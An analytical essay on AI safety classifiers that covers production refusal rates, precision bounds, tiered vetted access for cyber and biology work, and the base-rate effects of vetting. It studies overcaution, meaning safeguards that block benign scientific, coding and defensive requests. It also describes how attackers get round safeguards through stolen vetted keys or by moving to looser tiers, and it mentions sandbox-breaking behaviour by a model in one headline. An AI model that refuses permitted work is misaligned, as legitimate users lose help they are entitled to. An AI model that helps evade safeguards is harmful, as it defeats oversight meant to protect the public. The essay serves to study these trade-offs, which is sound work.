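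A second comparison shows that the refusal rate on a reference set can be a poor predictor of the rate in production. For the first two systems in the table, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. For the cascade of two language models, they set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone, and the whole cascade refused 0.036% in production. An operator who expected any of these systems to refuse 0.1% in production would have overestimated the rate by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.8. When Karne applied thresholds set on WildChat to another collection, his monitors flagged a larger share than intended.

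A lower base rate in production could explain the gap, but it would have to be much lower. If the exchange classifier detects 90% of harmful requests and both sources contain the same kinds of harmful and benign requests, WildChat's base rate would have to exceed production's by (0.1% − 0.038%) / 0.9, or about 0.07%. That is roughly one extra request for forbidden weapons content in every 1,450. The flag rates alone can't distinguish this explanation from a different mix of benign requests, which seems at least as likely, for instance if production traffic contains more coding and fewer questions about chemistry.

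Overall flag rates also don't show who gets flagged. When Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and two external classifiers to the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Google's Gemini probe showed the same pattern with benign security questions. If scientific requests made up 1% of traffic and received all the flags, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused 5% of them. The second stage probably corrects some of the probe's mistakes on science, but the overall rate doesn't show how many.

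### Fewer blocks on newer models

Anthropic's 2026 models have much broader safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity and most biology. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it gave a flag rate of less than 5% of sessions. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% rate for exchanges, because a session contains many exchanges. If a session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges.

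For later versions, Anthropic has mostly published relative changes in how often its safeguards intervene, instead of the rates themselves. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards per session than on Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing, blocks fell by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1, with drops of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before.

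Such a drop does limit how precise the old system could have been. If Fable 5.2 blocks every harmful request that its predecessor blocked, and the traffic hasn't changed, then all the blocks that disappeared were false positives. They made up 55% of Fable 5.1's blocks, so its precision was at most 45%. By the same reasoning, the 85% cut in biology blocks that Anthropic made in August means that Fable 5's original biology safeguards had a precision of at most 15%. Both limits depend on Anthropic's claim that robustness stayed the same, which outsiders can't check from these figures.

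They also depend on which flags count as unnecessary. Part of the improvement in Fable 5.1 came from a rule change, because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. A flag on a request to do that was correct under the rules in June, but would have been a false positive in September.

Developers often publish detection figures without a false positive rate. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, its new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more benign coding requests, but gave no rate from which to calculate precision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims that the model handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, also without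 giving rates.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

In October 2026 Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating incidents. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Specialized Access is for the few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure.

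Anthropic tested the effect on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten simulated cyber operations, each attempted five times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

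Every row used the same model and tasks, so the difference comes from the safeguards assigned to each type of user. Since all the tasks were offensive, the 46 blocks under Defense Access are what Anthropic intended. The test doesn't measure how often that tier refuses the defensive work it is meant to allow.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for authorised attacks. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of GPT-6 Astra helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but blocks users from creating exploits. An OpenAI help page says that Blue approval brings "reduced refusals" on GPT-6 Sol. On Astra, Blue users get them only if their organisation also has Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires the Red tier itself. OpenAI therefore requires more vetting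 to relax safeguards on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more conservative, and extend them to a wider range of dual-use requests, for users flagged as potentially high-risk. A user who is wrongly flagged may therefore get worse answers to all later questions.

None of these documents shows that a company moved the threshold of an activation probe. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promises "reduced blocking classifiers", and OpenAI promises reduced refusals. Either change could involve a different threshold, different rules or a disabled classifier. Anthropic's tiers differ by activity, which suggests that at least the rules change.

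### The reasons companies give

Both companies justify applying different safeguards to different users by citing the damage misuse could do and the needs of legitimate users. Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and argues that strict public safeguards limit what attackers can do, while defenders need the strongest tools. For biology, it has cited the possibility of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber to the high refusal rates many defenders had encountered.

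Under the least-cost rule, these arguments concern the costs of a miss and of a false positive. Neither company supports them with a base rate for the public or for vetted users. The admission criteria come closest to doing so, since OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, which matter largely because they change the probability of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra once the model had "the right calibration", but OpenAI meant a balance between helping defenders and limiting misuse, not calibrated scores.

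### The case for vetting

Vetting supports looser safeguards because it lowers the base rate of harmful requests and because refusals do more harm to people with serious work to do. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as refusing an ordinary user. On the general chat service, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 10 to justify a refusal. On the vetted platform for security teams, the base rate is a tenth as high and a refusal might do five times as much harm, so the required ratio would rise to 500.

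On the general service, the example monitor's flag has a ratio of 900, so refusing flagged requests is clearly right. On the vetted platform, the ratio is only 165 because so many benign requests resemble attacks, and refusing does more harm than good. An operator who kept the public safeguards on the vetted platform would be applying a policy that doesn't suit its users.

The argument weakens if a miss on the vetted platform is also worse, for example because an intruder there could carry out a whole attack. If a miss there were three times as bad, the required ratio would fall to 167, and the arguments on each side would be about equally strong. Anthropic seems to reason this way about the worst cases, since its safeguards block the deployment of ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems even under Red Team Access.

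Vetted access also replaces some blocking with surveillance. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain data, for 30 days by default according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so that it can look for misuse. A false alarm in a later review need not interrupt anyone's work, but the review may find an attack only after the model has helped with it. Some customers can keep an existing exemption from data retention until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own infrastructure.

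How far vetting lowers the base rate depends on who applies. Suppose that one account in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious users are ten times as likely as others to apply for a tier with fewer blocks. About one applicant in 100 is then malicious. If reviewers admit 80% of legitimate applicants and 4% of malicious ones, the odds that an account is malicious fall by a factor of 20, to about one in 2,000. That is only half the base rate among all accounts, even though reviewers rejected 96% of malicious applicants. If they admitted 0.4% of malicious applicants instead, about one admitted account in 20,000 would be malicious.

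### Stolen access and attackers who move

An attacker can skip the review by taking over an account that has passed it. In the case Anthropic described, criminals used a stolen company key for three weeks, though it gave them only ordinary access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that Opus 5.5 completes 67.6% of the simulated operations without any safeguards. With Red Team Access, it completed 68%. On these tasks, a stolen Red Team account would therefore be as useful to an attacker as a model without safeguards, while with a stolen Defense account the model would complete 8%.

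A single stolen key can change a small tier's base rate. If 5,000 vetted customers each send 2,000 requests a week, and one request in 100,000 is harmful, the tier receives 100 harmful requests a week. If a stolen key adds 1,000 harmful requests in a week, the base rate rises elevenfold, to about 1 in 9,100. A threshold based on the customers' vetting is then far too lenient, even though the vetting is as good as before.

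Companies try to keep outsiders from using accounts that have looser safeguards. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or share it with outsiders, and in its Codex app, reduced refusals stay off until a user turns them on for a request. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some manually vetted users from its weapons classifiers after examining their information security, and it paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials. These measures make account theft more difficult or help companies notice it, but the companies haven't published how often it happens.

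Attackers may also apply to the looser tier in larger numbers once the public one blocks them, and the smaller the looser tier is, the more this raises its share of harmful requests. Suppose the public tier receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and a looser, vetted tier receives a million, 10 of them harmful. If 5% of the harmful requests move across, the public tier still has 950, but the vetted tier now has 60, six times as many as before.

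The base rate then depends partly on the safeguards, so an operator who sets thresholds from past traffic can get them wrong. Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive and the vetted tier starts with strict safeguards. The table gives the expected loss per million requests, measured in false-positive equivalents.

| | Harmful requests | False positives | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
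| Strict: 1% false positives, 5% misses | 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 15,000 |
| Loose: 0.1% false positives, 10% misses, if attackers stay away | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 11,000 |
| Loose, if attackers come | 50 | 1,000 | 5 | 51,000 |

Judged by last month's base rate, the loose safeguards look better. They turn out to be more than three times as costly as the strict ones, because harmful requests were rare partly thanks to the strictness. The operator should instead compare each policy at the base rate which that policy would produce. With π(t) for the base rate under threshold t, the quantity to minimise per request is

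(1 − π(t)) · C_FP · false positive rate(t) + π(t) · C_FN · miss rate(t).

An operator who runs both tiers should also subtract the harm that attackers would have caused in the tier they left. Their move adds little harm overall if they would have succeeded there anyway, but most of the harm is new if they left a public tier that blocks nearly all attacks.

Nobody outside the companies can estimate π(t), because that requires base rates for each tier before and after a change. The available evidence concerns attackers' willingness to adapt. Anthropic reports that people who copy a model's abilities by training on its replies often use thousands of fake accounts. People prepared to do that would probably also fill in an application form, though a review of an organisation's legitimacy is harder to pass than a sign-up page. An operator can learn more by first loosening safeguards for a random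 part of a tier, or by auditing the tier again soon after each change. A random trial would miss attackers who arrive only once the looser access is widely known.

### Users without an institution

Vetting relies on credentials, and some legitimate users have none. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its Red tier. Independent researchers can qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which a beginner can't have. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered it only to a set of organisations in the United States. OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with vetted customers, which annoyed users and led its chief executive, Sam Altman, to apologise, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

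Verifying some users can raise the base rate of malicious use among the rest. Suppose 1,000 people want help with exploits and 10 of them mean harm, a base rate of 1%. If 90% of the legitimate users move to a vetted tier, 99 remain with the 10 attackers, and the base rate in that group rises to about 9%. An independent researcher who remains in the group and asks the same question as last year would then be treated more strictly under the least-cost rule, although nothing about that researcher has changed.

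OpenAI uses identity checks to keep access as broad as possible without opening powerful tools to everyone, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. In April 2026 it was extending its earlier programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reported. Individuals can still apply for Daybreak Blue, but it does not reduce the refusals they get from GPT-6.2 Astra.

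Broad verification helps unaffiliated users but weakens vetting, because a check that thousands of strangers can pass is also easier for an attacker to pass. Setting different requirements for different activities reduces this conflict. A beginner with a confirmed identity could get help analysing malware, where wrongly admitting someone does limited damage, while tests on live systems would still require proof that the owner agreed. The damage a single attacker could do may justify excluding some honest individuals from the most dangerous tasks. Excluding them from routine defensive work, which both companies say they want to encourage, is much harder to justify.
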